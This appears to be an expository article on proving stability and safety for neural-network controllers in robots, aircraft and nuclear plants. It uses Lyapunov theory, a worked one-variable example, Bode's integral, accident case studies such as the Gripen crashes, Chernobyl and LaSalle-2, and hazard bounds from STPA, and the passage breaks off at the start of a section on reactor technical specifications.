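# Safety requirements for learning controllers in robots, power plants and other hazardous systems

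## Controllers, feedback and stability: the basic ideas

A control system keeps a physical quantity near a wanted value by measuring it and acting on the measurement. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and other control systems keep walking robots upright and hold the pressure in power-station boilers steady. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions themselves, either as a short formula with a few adjustable numbers or as a calculation on a mathematical model of the machine. A learning controller is a rule obtained by training on recorded data or in simulation, and it often takes the form of a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe such networks as increasingly common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power-system regulation.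 They hold that good test results are not enough in these applications and that the designer should prove properties such as stability.

A wrong action by the controller of a robot or power plant can injure people or destroy equipment, so the people responsible need an argument that the machine will stay within safe limits. That argument is harder to make for a trained controller, because a neural network with thousands of weights is too long a formula to check by eye. The argument starts with stability, which roughly means that the machine stays near its operating point, and returns to it, after a small push.

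### The loop

Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. In a robot that balances on two wheels, the plant is the robot itself. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the motor torques, determines what happens next: the lean of the body, how fast the lean is changing, and the position and speed of the wheels. The motors are the actuators, the parts through which the controller moves the plant. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as a person bumping into the robot.

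The same terms apply to a boiler. Its state includes the water level, the steam pressure and the temperature of the metal. The feedwater valve and the burner are actuators. Disturbances include a sudden increase in the steam drawn by the turbine and a sudden inflow of cold feedwater.

A controller that reads sensors on the plant and drives its actuators forms a closed loop with the plant. Caltech's companion page to a textbook on the subject defines feedback as an interconnection of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. If the connection is broken, the system is open loop. The control department at LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, teaches that a controller should reduce the effect of load disturbances and follow commands, without passing on too much measurement noise or depending too closely on the exact properties of the plant.

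How much the controller has to do depends on how the plant behaves without it. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT course notes (2024), uses a simple model, dq/dt = aq. If a is negative, a displacement q decays by itself; if a is zero, it stays constant; if a is positive, it grows exponentially. The water level in a boiler is close to the a = 0 case, because any mismatch between feedwater and steam flow accumulates. The balancing robot has a positive a, because gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans.

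### Rules written by hand and rules obtained by training

The most common conventional controller is PID (proportional-integral-derivative). It computes the action u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt, where e is the error, the desired value minus the measured one. The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its trend, and an engineer tunes the gains K₁, K₂ and K₃. Model-based controllers instead use equations that describe the plant. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer searches at every step for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function over the next stretch of time, subject to the actuator limits. It applies the first action and then searches again.

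Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program runs the controller on the plant, or far more often on a simulation of it, and gives each step a numerical reward. A training algorithm then shifts the network's weights towards actions that led to a higher total reward.

In imitation learning, the designer records what a teacher does in many states and trains a network to reproduce the action from the state. The teacher may be a human operator or a slower controller. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) includes a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller (MPC). Evaluating such a small network takes far less computing than solving an optimisation problem at every step, as MPC does.

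Whether a learned controller is still training matters a great deal, whichever method produced it. If the designer freezes the weights before use, the controller is an ordinary function u = π(x) of the state x. The closed loop dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) is then one fixed system, and a proof about it stays valid as long as the plant does not change. If the controller keeps adapting in use, its weights w change according to an update rule, dw/dt = h(w, x), and become part of the state. A network with 10,000 weights adds 10,000 variables to a plant that may have had four, and a proof for one set of weights does not cover later weights unless it also covers the update rule.

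### Staying near and coming back

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in if nothing disturbs it. A pencil lying on a table is at an equilibrium, but so is a pencil balanced exactly on its tip, so being at an equilibrium is not enough to show that a system is safe.

An equilibrium is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, provided that the state starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging downwards is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small nudge it keeps swinging forever with the same amplitude. Friction in the pivot makes it asymptotically stable.

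Asymptotic stability requires that a system stay near its equilibrium after a small disturbance and also return to it. A system can return without staying near. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in polar coordinates, with dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2). Every trajectory except the one that sits at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0, but one that starts just past that point, on the side where θ grows, travels round the entire circle first. Tedrake shows the same behaviour in a controller that swings a pendulum up by pumping energy into it. The upright position attracts the pendulum, but a small disturbance there may send it all the way round again. A robot with this property could make a large movement before recovering from a nudge.

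Few machines return to equilibrium from every starting state. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to it. An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. A region of attraction is always invariant, because every state on a trajectory back to the equilibrium is also one from which the loop returns. Many invariant sets are much smaller than the region of attraction.

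In symbols, let dx/dt = f(x) be the closed loop without disturbance, x* the equilibrium and ‖·‖ a measure of distance:

- Equilibrium: f(x*) = 0.
- Stable: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x*‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.
- Asymptotically stable: stable, and there is a δ₂ > 0 such that ‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ₂ implies x(t) → x* as t → ∞.
- Region of attraction: the set of all x(0) for which x(t) → x*.
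- Invariant set S: x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0.

A digital controller acts in steps, so the loop becomes x(k+1) = g(x(k)). The equilibrium condition becomes g(x*) = x*, and the other definitions stay the same with k in place of t.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Checking these definitions directly requires solving the equations of motion from every starting state, and for most plants there is no known formula for the solution. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to check stability without solving the equations.

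A pendulum of mass m and length l with friction b has total energy E = ½ml²(dθ/dt)² − mgl cos θ. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion gives dE/dt = −b(dθ/dt)², so the energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves. Tedrake uses this to show, without computing a trajectory, that the pendulum settles. Lyapunov's theorem extends the argument to any function that behaves like an energy, whether or not it has a physical meaning.

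In continuous time, let D be a region around x* and V a continuously differentiable function such that V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D. Along any trajectory, V changes at the rate dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x), the slope of V times the velocity of the state. If dV/dt ≤ 0 throughout D, then x* is stable. If dV/dt < 0 everywhere in D except at x*, then x* is asymptotically stable. In either case, V is called a Lyapunov function.

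In discrete time, a difference replaces the rate, and the condition becomes V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0, so V must be lower after the step than before it.

Dahleh and colleagues argue roughly as follows that a falling V proves the state returns to x*. Suppose the state must stay within distance ε of x*. On the sphere of that radius, V has a positive minimum m. Near x*, V is below m, because V is continuous and equals zero at x*. A trajectory that starts there can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to m and V never rises. So x* is stable. V also keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it must approach some value c. If c were positive, the state would remain outside some small ball around x*, where V falls at no less than some fixed rate γ. After a time V(0)/γ, V would have to be negative, which is impossible. So c is zero, and because V is zero only at x*, the state approaches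 x*.

The pendulum's energy does not quite meet the strict condition, since dE/dt is zero at the top of each swing. LaSalle's theorem, a later refinement, covers this case by showing that the state converges to the largest invariant set on which dV/dt = 0. A pendulum that has stopped partway up does not stay there, so that state is not in the invariant set.

Even if V falls throughout D, a trajectory that starts in D may not converge to the equilibrium, because it can leave D while V is still falling, and nothing is known about what happens outside D. A level set avoids this problem. It contains all states with V(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is small enough for the set to be bounded and to lie inside D. V cannot rise there, so the state cannot leave the set. Tedrake states that such a set is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. The discrete-time theorem that Li and colleagues use has the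 same structure. It requires an invariant set S and a decrease V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0, and it implies that S belongs to the region of attraction.

The theorem provides no method for finding V. If one candidate fails, the system may still be stable, since another candidate might work. For a neural controller, even checking a given V takes substantial computation and has its own research literature.

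### A system small enough to check by hand

One plant with a single state variable is enough to show all of this:

dx/dt = x + u + d

The action u can take values between −1 and 1, the disturbance d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and there is a hazard whenever |x| exceeds 0.8. The controller is u = −3x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1. It has a proportional gain of 3 and no integral or derivative terms.

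The equation greatly simplifies the balancing robot. Tedrake shows that with heavy damping a pendulum's acceleration drops out of its equation of motion, leaving the angle as the only state. Near the upright position, gravity then increases the lean at a rate proportional to the lean itself. The equation becomes dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, when the lean is measured in units of the largest lean the motor can hold against gravity and time is scaled to match. A model of a real robot needs at least one more state, the rate of lean.

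With d = 0 and V = x², dV/dt = 2x·dx/dt. The loop has three regimes for positive x and mirror-image regimes for negative x.

| x | u | dx/dt | dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | −3x | −2x | −4x², negative |
| 1/3 to 1 | −1 | x − 1, negative | 2x(x − 1), negative |
| above 1 | −1 | x − 1, positive | 2x(x − 1), positive |

V is zero at x = 0, positive elsewhere, and decreasing over time for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so x = 0 is asymptotically stable. Each set x² ≤ ρ with ρ below 1 is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction, and together these sets fill the interval |x| < 1. At x = 1, the full control action only cancels the growth, so the state stays there. Above 1, the state grows without bound. The region of attraction is therefore exactly |x| < 1.

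The state returns quickly from most starting points but slowly from those near the edge. From x = 0.8 it takes 1.2 time units to fall to 1/3, where the actuator comes off its limit, and from 0.99 it takes 4.2. From 1.01 it reaches 2 after 4.6 time units and never returns.

Beyond x = 1 the actuator is too weak for any controller, trained or not, to bring the state back, because even at full strength it gives dx/dt = x − 1, which is positive. A bad controller can also fail closer to zero. A network that had settled on u = −0.5x would give dx/dt = 0.5x near zero, and the state would drift away from every start except zero. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification* treats a plant whose actuator saturates at 1 and −1. No controller stabilises that plant from every start, so only a local analysis makes sense. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025)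 handles linear feedback with a cut-off, the same kind of rule as u = −3x, for plants with many states. It also builds its region of attraction from a level set of a quadratic V. Designers of neural controllers can build the limit into the network, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does, so that no setting of the weights can command more than the actuator can deliver.

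If a computer measures x every 0.1 time units and holds u constant in between, the exact step is x(k+1) = 1.105x(k) + 0.105u(k). For |x| up to 1/3, this becomes x(k+1) = 0.79x(k). Each step then multiplies V by about 0.62, so the condition of Li and colleagues holds there with κ of about 0.38. When x is between 1/3 and 1, each step multiplies the gap between x and 1 by 1.105, so x moves towards zero without overshooting it, and V falls there too.

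With the disturbance included, the loop near zero obeys dx/dt = −2x + d, and a steady d of 0.1 brings it to rest at x = 0.05 rather than at zero. A state that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 0.05 stays there, because at the edge of that interval the controller's pull at least matches the largest disturbance. The smaller interval |x| ≤ 0.01 is not invariant, since a disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state out of it. Tedrake finds the same pattern in a similar one-dimensional example, where a large level set is invariant under every permitted disturbance and a smaller one inside it is not.

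The hazard limit of 0.8 lies inside the region of attraction. Without disturbance, a system that starts at x = 0.95 ends at zero, but x stays above 0.8 for the first 1.4 time units.

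## Why an unstable control loop is dangerous in itself

Engineers who design hazardous machines check stability before performance. Performance figures, such as how quickly a robot straightens up or how little fuel a boiler burns, describe behaviour near the operating point, and an unstable loop does not stay there. A sluggish but stable boiler controller wastes some fuel, whereas an unstable one can damage the plant by driving the valves and burner to their limits. This can happen even when every part is working, because ordinary sensor noise is enough to start it.

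Some systems diverge without active control, while others settle by themselves unless a controller pushes them too hard or too late. If something goes wrong and the operator switches off the controller, a system that settles by itself recovers, but a balancing robot falls over.

### Plants that diverge on their own

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of the first Bode Lecture, which Gunter Stein gave in 1989, treats "unstable" as nearly a synonym for "dangerous". Several of its examples are aircraft whose lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, so that when the nose rises a little, the extra lift pushes it up further. Designers choose this because a stable aeroplane needs a tail that pushes downwards, which reduces lift and adds weight. A nuclear reactor can also be unstable, if a rise in power makes more steam and more steam raises the power.

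The worked plant dx/dt = x + u + d behaves in the same way. From here on, one time unit is a second. With the controller off and no disturbance, the state grows from x = 0.01 as 0.01eᵗ and reaches the hazard limit of 0.8 after ln 80, or about 4.4 seconds. With a growth rate ten times larger, it takes 0.44 seconds. Starting closer to zero adds little time, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the starting state. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 2.3 seconds at the slow rate and 0.23 at the fast one. Even from exactly zero, a steady disturbance of 0.1 takes the slow plant to 0.8 in 2.2 seconds.

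With 4.4 seconds to act, an alert operator with a hand on the lever might save the plant, but nobody can notice a deviation, choose a response and carry it out in 0.44 seconds. Stein gives growth rates for several real systems, and the same calculation shows how much time each one allows.

| Plant | Growth rate per second | Time to double | Time to grow eightyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked plant | 1 | 0.69 s | 4.4 s |
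| Broomstick 3 m long | 1.8 | 0.39 s | 2.4 s |
| Chernobyl unit 4, last seconds | 1.5 to 2 | 0.35 to 0.46 s | 2.2 to 2.9 s |
| Gripen fighter | about 3 | 0.23 s | 1.5 s |
| X-29 research aircraft, worst case | 6 | 0.12 s | 0.73 s |

As a stick of length L starts to fall from upright, its tilt grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. By this formula, flying the X-29 without automatic help would be like balancing a one-foot stick, which Stein does not expect a pilot to manage for long.

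### When the controller causes the instability

The rule u = −3x is stable when it acts continuously, and it is also stable on a computer that updates the action every 0.1 seconds. Let T be the time between updates. While the computer holds u constant, the plant's equation gives x(k+1) = eᵀx(k) + (eᵀ − 1)u(k). Putting in u = −3x gives

x(k+1) = (3 − 2eᵀ)x(k)

as long as |x| is no more than 1/3, where the actuator reaches its limit. The state shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires eᵀ < 2, or T < ln 2, about 0.69 seconds. At T = 0.41 the factor is zero, and the state lands on the target in one step. At T = 0.8 it is about −1.45, so each update overshoots zero and ends further away than it began.

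From 0.01, the state goes to −0.015, 0.021, −0.031 and so on, and passes 1/3 in size after ten updates. Beyond that size, the controller reaches its actuator limit of 1, and the state stops growing steadily and swings irregularly, by up to 0.48 on either side of zero, without ever settling. If T is above ln 3, about 1.1 seconds, a single update near x = 1/3 can move the state past −1, and no action can bring it back from there.

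The controller acts on an old measurement, so it keeps pushing after the state has crossed zero. A higher gain makes the push stronger and the overshoot larger. For a general gain K in u = −Kx, the loop is stable only if K lies between 1 and (eᵀ + 1)/(eᵀ − 1). The upper limit is 20 at T = 0.1 and 2.6 at T = 0.8, so a gain of 2 would have kept the loop stable on the slower computer. Training that rewards a fast return to zero in a simulator without delay will favour high gains, and the designer may discover the upper limit only on the real machine.

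The same thing happens to a plant that returns to zero by itself, such as dx/dt = −x + u. With u = −3x and an update every 0.8 seconds, each step multiplies x by −1.20, and the upper limit on the gain is again 2.6. But this plant has no lower limit. A gain of zero is safe, so switching off the controller protects it.

### Bode's integral

These limits apply to one family of controllers. Stein's main argument applies to all of them, and it rests on a result by Hendrik Bode, after whom the lecture is named. Add a small oscillation of frequency ω to the quantity under control. The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of the oscillation that remains with feedback, divided by its size without. Where |S| is below 1, feedback helps, and where it is above 1, feedback makes matters worse. In a linear loop with one measurement and one actuator,

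∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the plant's diverging modes).

For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so every improvement at one frequency brings an equal deterioration at others, on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable plant the deterioration exceeds the improvement. This holds for every controller that stabilises the loop, provided that plant and controller both respond more and more weakly as frequency increases. Any diverging modes in the controller also add to the right-hand side.

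The worked example confirms this when the actuator has a realistic lag, say 0.1 seconds. With a gain of 3 and s = iω, the sensitivity is S = (s − 1)(s + 10)/((s + 4)(s + 5)). Its magnitude is 0.5 for very slow disturbances, reaches 1 at 2.2 radians per second and peaks at 1.26 near 5.5 radians per second. The integral is (π/2)(1 + 10 − 4 − 5) = π, as expected for a growth rate of 1. On the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u, the same controller and actuator cut slow disturbances to a quarter of their size, and the integral is zero.

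Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt". When a designer digs a hole at some frequencies, the dirt piles up at others. All of it has to fit below a frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because hardware behaves predictably only up to that frequency. Above Ω, structures bend, computers sample too slowly and valves lag. Even when the dirt is spread as evenly as possible below Ω, it amplifies disturbances by a factor of e^(πp/Ω), where p is the plant's growth rate. That factor is 1.4 when Ω is ten times p and 4.8 when Ω is only twice p. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that Ω should be at least ten times p.

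The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a growth rate of 6 per second. The bending of its fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited Ω to about 40 radians per second, so the ratio was below seven. Stein calculated that the sensitivity had to peak at about 1.75 if the aircraft was also to respond well to slow commands. A peak of that size leaves a phase margin of about 35 degrees, but the military required 45. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle of the oscillation, that a loop tolerates before oscillations grow. Several teams worked on the design with automatic optimisation tools, but none found a controller that met the requirement, and they discovered the limit only late and after heated arguments. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

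Training a neural network is also an automatic search, and no reward function can change p or Ω. A network that is slow to evaluate can lower Ω. Stein estimates that a computer updating 80 times a second handles signals up to 30 or 40 radians per second. On that basis, a network updating 20 times a second handles about 10 at best, and the smallest possible amplification for the X-29 would be 6.6. Bode's integral strictly covers only linear loops, and neural networks are nonlinear. But a smooth network with frozen weights is nearly linear for small motions around the operating point, so the limit still applies there. For large motions, actuator limits add further difficulties.

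### A controller that nobody can switch off

If the plant diverges without control, the controller has to keep working for as long as the machine runs. Stein puts the failure rate of the best electronic equipment at one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far too high for an aircraft that depends on such equipment. The usual remedy is to run several copies and use the majority output. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two of three fail in that hour is about 3 in 100 million.

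Voting between redundant copies of a controller causes problems when the controller learns in use. Each copy reads its own noisy sensors, so the copies' parameters slowly drift apart until healthy copies disagree. Engineers can prevent this by feeding all the copies identical data. Even then, voting gives no protection against a design error or bad training, because every copy takes the same wrong action.

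The Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable by design, had three digital channels and three analogue backups, but two aircraft still crashed. The first, a prototype, crashed while landing in February 1989. The accident board found that the pilot's stick movements exceeded the values assumed in the design, which used up the stability margin at the critical frequency and led to a growing pitch oscillation (Aerogrammet, 1989).

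The second crash happened at an air display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993 (Swedish accident investigation authority, SHK, *Rapport ML 1993:3*, 1993). The pilot was leaving a slow turn and briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and lagged behind the commands, so the aircraft responded late. The pilot corrected, and each correction added to the swing. This is called pilot-induced oscillation. Within about 2.5 seconds the pitching was too large to stop, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

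SHK found that the aircraft had worked as designed, apart from a faulty cockpit display that did not contribute to the accident. The flaw was in the balance between stick, software and control surfaces, and every Gripen had it. The warning for control surfaces moving at their limit reached the pilot only after he had lost control. Engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, without analysing how the delay affected each one.

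Lag of this kind reduces the phase margin. In the worked system, u = −3x becomes unstable with a constant delay of 0.44 seconds between measurement and action. In *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (1997), Saab's Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen gave the typical phase margin for such a fighter as 45 degrees and warned that it drops drastically when a control surface reaches its speed limit.

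### Chernobyl and LaSalle-2

Stein's most dramatic example is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded on 26 April 1986 during a low-power test. In that type of reactor, more steam could increase power. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) confirms that the net feedback from a rise in power was positive at the time, so any rise caused a further rise. The emergency rods needed 18 seconds to enter the core fully, enough time for power to double about forty times at Stein's estimated growth rate. The rods also tended to raise power at first, because each had a graphite section below it that pushed water out of the lower core as the rod came down, and water absorbs more neutrons than graphite.

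Stein relied on information from 1986, some of which the IAEA has since corrected. He wrote that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. Neither the design nor the operating instructions contained such a ban, although the IAEA thinks they should have. He also thought that automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had not disabled safety circuits. The IAEA now doubts that one of these, the shutdown triggered by the turbine, would have saved it, given the effect of the rods as they entered the core. It considers that the emergency insertion of the rods may well have been decisive, but it does not settle what started the final rise in power. An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputes that the slowing coolant pumps contributed, arguing that the automatic regulator coped and power did not increase in that phase. Stein's central claim,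 that hardware, people and rules together drove the reactor into a state with no safe way back, still holds, although the design deserves more of the blame than he knew.

The LaSalle-2 reactor in Illinois had the opposite kind of feedback, since more steam lowered its power. Such feedback normally steadies a reactor, but it can cause growing swings if it acts late. On 9 March 1988 a technician opened the wrong valve, and a false signal stopped both pumps that drive water through the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (1988) explains the loop that probably followed, in which no controller took part. Steam lowered the power, which led to less steam and less resistance to flow, so more cold water entered and the power rose again.

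NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) describes the sequence in detail. About five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw the power swinging between 25 and 50 per cent every two to three seconds. The true swings were larger than the recorders could show. The operators tried to restart the pumps but failed, which was fortunate because, as the NRC later warned, a restart would have sent cold water into an already unstable core. Seven minutes after the pumps stopped, the automatic protection system shut the reactor down at 118 per cent power, just as the operators were about to do it by hand. The fuel stayed within its limits.

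### Why good test runs are not enough

In all three cases, someone had known about the danger but judged that it would not arise. Saab had established that the Gripen could stall in this way, but considered the margin sufficient because it believed no pilot would steer like that. SHK called this judgement reasonable but thought the evidence should have prompted deeper analysis. Tests at a sister plant had revealed the Chernobyl rod effect in 1983, but the IAEA describes a widespread view that the conditions for it would never occur. At LaSalle, the operating company had not adopted the manufacturer's advice on oscillations because its calculations showed a stable core.

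Experience seemed to support such judgements. The Gripen's pilot had flown about 50 displays in that type of aircraft. The NRC found 167 cases since 1980 in which American reactors of LaSalle's general type had lost one or both pumps while running, but no diverging oscillation other than LaSalle's. That record was weaker than it looked, because plants did not have to report small oscillations, and reactors abroad had already had large ones. After LaSalle, the NRC (1988) issued a bulletin asking operators to make sure their procedures, instruments and training were adequate. But a similar event occurred at another American reactor in August 1992, and the NRC had to send a team there (NRC, *Inspection Report 50-397/92-30*).

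One reason test runs can miss an instability is that they are too short. If training had produced u = −0.9x for the plant in the worked example, the loop would obey dx/dt = 0.1x. A ten-second run starting at x = 0.01 would end at x = 0.027, which looks like harmless drift, but x would reach 0.8 after 44 seconds.

Test coverage is another problem. With a single state variable, one run from 0.9 to zero passes through every state in between, so testing looks more thorough than it would be with more variables. With four or twelve variables, each run traces a thin curve and leaves almost all of the states unvisited. A network can behave well along every tested curve and badly a short distance away. If its weights keep changing in use, earlier runs tested a different controller.

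Test conditions also differ from service. Saab compared three test pilots' landings in flight and in the simulator, in similar turbulence. All three moved the stick less in the simulator. On Saab's measure of stick activity, one scored 24 in flight and 7 in the simulator, and another scored 11 and 2. So the simulator put less strain on the control loop than real flying did. The aircraft that crashed in 1993 was also lighter than the test aircraft and had lower stick forces.

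Failure-free running can support a statistical claim about how often a system fails, but a stability proof also covers cases that nobody has run. The Lyapunov argument for u = −3x requires checking one inequality over the interval |x| < 1, and the result holds for every starting point in that interval at all later times. In the digital version, if each update multiplies the state by a factor between −1 and 1, the state moves closer to zero at every update.

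A stability proof covers only the model. The continuous-time proof for u = −3x is correct, but the same rule is unstable on a computer that updates every 0.8 seconds. The proof does give the designer a list of assumptions to check against the machine, such as the update interval, the actuator limits and the plant's growth rate. Even if these assumptions hold, the loop may cross a hazard limit while returning to equilibrium.

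The licensing calculation for LaSalle used wrong assumptions. It had predicted a decay ratio of 0.60, meaning that each swing would be 60 per cent as large as the one before and would soon die out. General Electric, the reactor's manufacturer, repeated the analysis with data recorded during the event and found the result highly sensitive to the assumed distribution of power in the core and to the flow conditions.

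## How a hazard is written as a bound on the plant's state

A stability proof shows that the plant's state returns to equilibrium, but it does not identify which states injure people. Engineers find those states by starting from the accident they want to prevent and working back to a limit on a quantity that a sensor can measure.

### From an accident to a number

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls an accident a loss, meaning any outcome that the people with a stake in the machine refuse to accept, such as a death, a polluted river or a city without electricity. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment.

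The part about the surroundings separates what engineers control from what they do not. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, whether anybody dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind blows out to sea. Leveson and Thomas also warn against some entries that beginners tend to list as hazards. "Brake failure" is a cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from one cause easily overlooks the others. Being in flight could lead to a crash in bad enough conditions, but flying is an aircraft's purpose, so the hazard has to be narrower, such as flying too close to another aircraft. Analysts then invert the hazard to get the requirement that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

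For the balancing robot, the loss is an injury to a bystander. The hazard is a lean large enough that the robot may fall, because in the worst case a bystander is standing next to it. A gyroscope and an accelerometer can measure the lean, so engineers can replace "may fall" with a limit on the lean angle. In the worked plant, dx/dt = x + u + d with u between −1 and 1 and d between −0.1 and 0.1, the limit is |x| ≤ 0.8.

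The last step is to add a margin for sensor error and for the time a backup takes to act. Suppose the main controller fails and pushes the wrong way with u = 1 while the disturbance is also at its worst, so that dx/dt = x + 1.1. A backup can command u = −1, but the command takes effect 0.1 seconds after the backup triggers. For x to be at most 0.8 at that point, it can be at most 1.9e^(−0.1) − 1.1, or 0.62, at the trigger. If the sensor may read 0.02 too low, the trigger has to be set at 0.60. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it would have to be set at 0.05, even with a perfect sensor. A steady disturbance can hold x at 0.05 when the main controller is working properly, so that backup would keep interrupting normal operation.

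### The safe set and the recoverable set

With several hazards and several state variables, the limits become a set of inequalities. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write each requirement as a condition that some function of the state is zero or greater. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The safe set contains every state that satisfies all the inequalities. Terms vary, and Hobbs and colleagues call this the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for a smaller, invariant set inside it.

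A system can be in the safe set now and outside it a second later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 125 metres to stop. From two feet away it could stop in time only if it were moving at 7 miles per hour or less. So the requirement "do not touch the wall" becomes a bound on distance that depends on speed. The distance must be at least v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate.

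The recoverable set contains the states from which some permitted control action can keep the plant in the safe set for ever. Other names for it are the viability kernel and the maximal safe set. With C for the safe set, U for the permitted actions and D for the possible disturbances:

- Safe set: C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every requirement i}.
- Recoverable set: all x(0) in C for which some control law with u(t) in U keeps x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0, whatever d(t) in D occurs.

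*Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which concerns the orientation of rotating bodies, gives the definition in this form, with the guarantee holding for any disturbance. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a controller that only checks at each step that it has not failed yet is inadequate, because it may reach a state where every available action leads to failure.

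In the worked plant, the controller needs u = −(x + 0.1) to stop x from growing when d = 0.1. At x = 0.8 that is −0.9, or 90% of the actuator's strength, so a designer can enforce a limit of 0.8 and every state in the safe set is recoverable. If the hazard began at 0.95, the controller would need u = −1.05 there, which is more than the actuator can deliver. The safe set would extend to 0.95, but the recoverable set would end at 0.9. Starting from 0.92, with full opposing action and the worst disturbance, x would reach 0.95 after 0.92 seconds.

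Training the controller for longer won't change this. The designer has to fit a stronger motor, shield the robot from disturbances or keep it below 0.9.

The recoverable set is hard to compute for larger plants. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation required by the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 points for the one-variable plant in the worked example, 100 million for a plant with four variables and 10²⁴ for one with twelve. Engineers usually use a smaller invariant set with a known control law instead. This is conservative because every such set lies inside the recoverable set, but it keeps the machine out of some states from which it could have recovered.

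Another shortcut is to look only a limited time ahead, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a probabilistic version of the recoverable set. A horizon that is too short can miss a violation. With a horizon of half a second, x = 0.92 in the worked plant would pass as recoverable under a limit of 0.95, because the state crosses the limit 0.42 seconds after the horizon ends.

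### Stable loops that are unsafe, and the reverse

Stability concerns where the state ends up, while safety concerns every state it passes through, so a control loop can have either property without the other. Many machines respond to a new target like a mass on a spring with friction. The damping ratio ζ measures the friction: at ζ = 0 the mass oscillates forever, and at ζ = 1 it settles without passing the target. In between, it overshoots by a fraction e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) of the step, which is 53 per cent for ζ = 0.2. Suppose a robot arm with this damping is commanded to move 0.6 metres towards a wall 0.8 metres away. With nothing in the way it would peak at 0.92 metres, so it hits the wall even though its control loop is asymptotically stable. To miss the wall, it needs a damping ratio above 0.33 or a shorter move.

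Disturbances can have the same effect. Under the rule u = −1.1x, the undisturbed worked plant follows dx/dt = −0.1x near zero, which is stable, and its region of attraction is |x| < 1, the same as for u = −3x. But if a steady disturbance of 0.1 acts from x = 0, the state passes 0.8 after 16 seconds and then 0.9, beyond which no controller can stop it. With u = −3x, the actuator is already at full strength at x = 0.8, so x falls there at a rate of at least 0.1 under any permitted disturbance. The interval |x| ≤ 0.8 is therefore invariant, which can be proved with a level set of V = x². A proportional gain of at least 1.125 is enough to keep the interval invariant, whereas stability alone needs only a gain above 1.

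An unstable loop can also keep the state within the limit. With u = −3x updated only every 0.8 seconds, the state never settles. But if it starts within 0.61 of zero, it stays within that range even under the worst permitted disturbance, so it never reaches the hazard at 0.8. The constant swings would still wear out the motor. A designer who wants both stability and safety looks for a Lyapunov function with a level set inside the safe set, then checks that the disturbance cannot push the state out of the region that level set encloses.

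### Nested limits in a nuclear plant

American reactor operators must write bounds of this kind into their licences. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) divides them into several categories, three of which concern running the plant.

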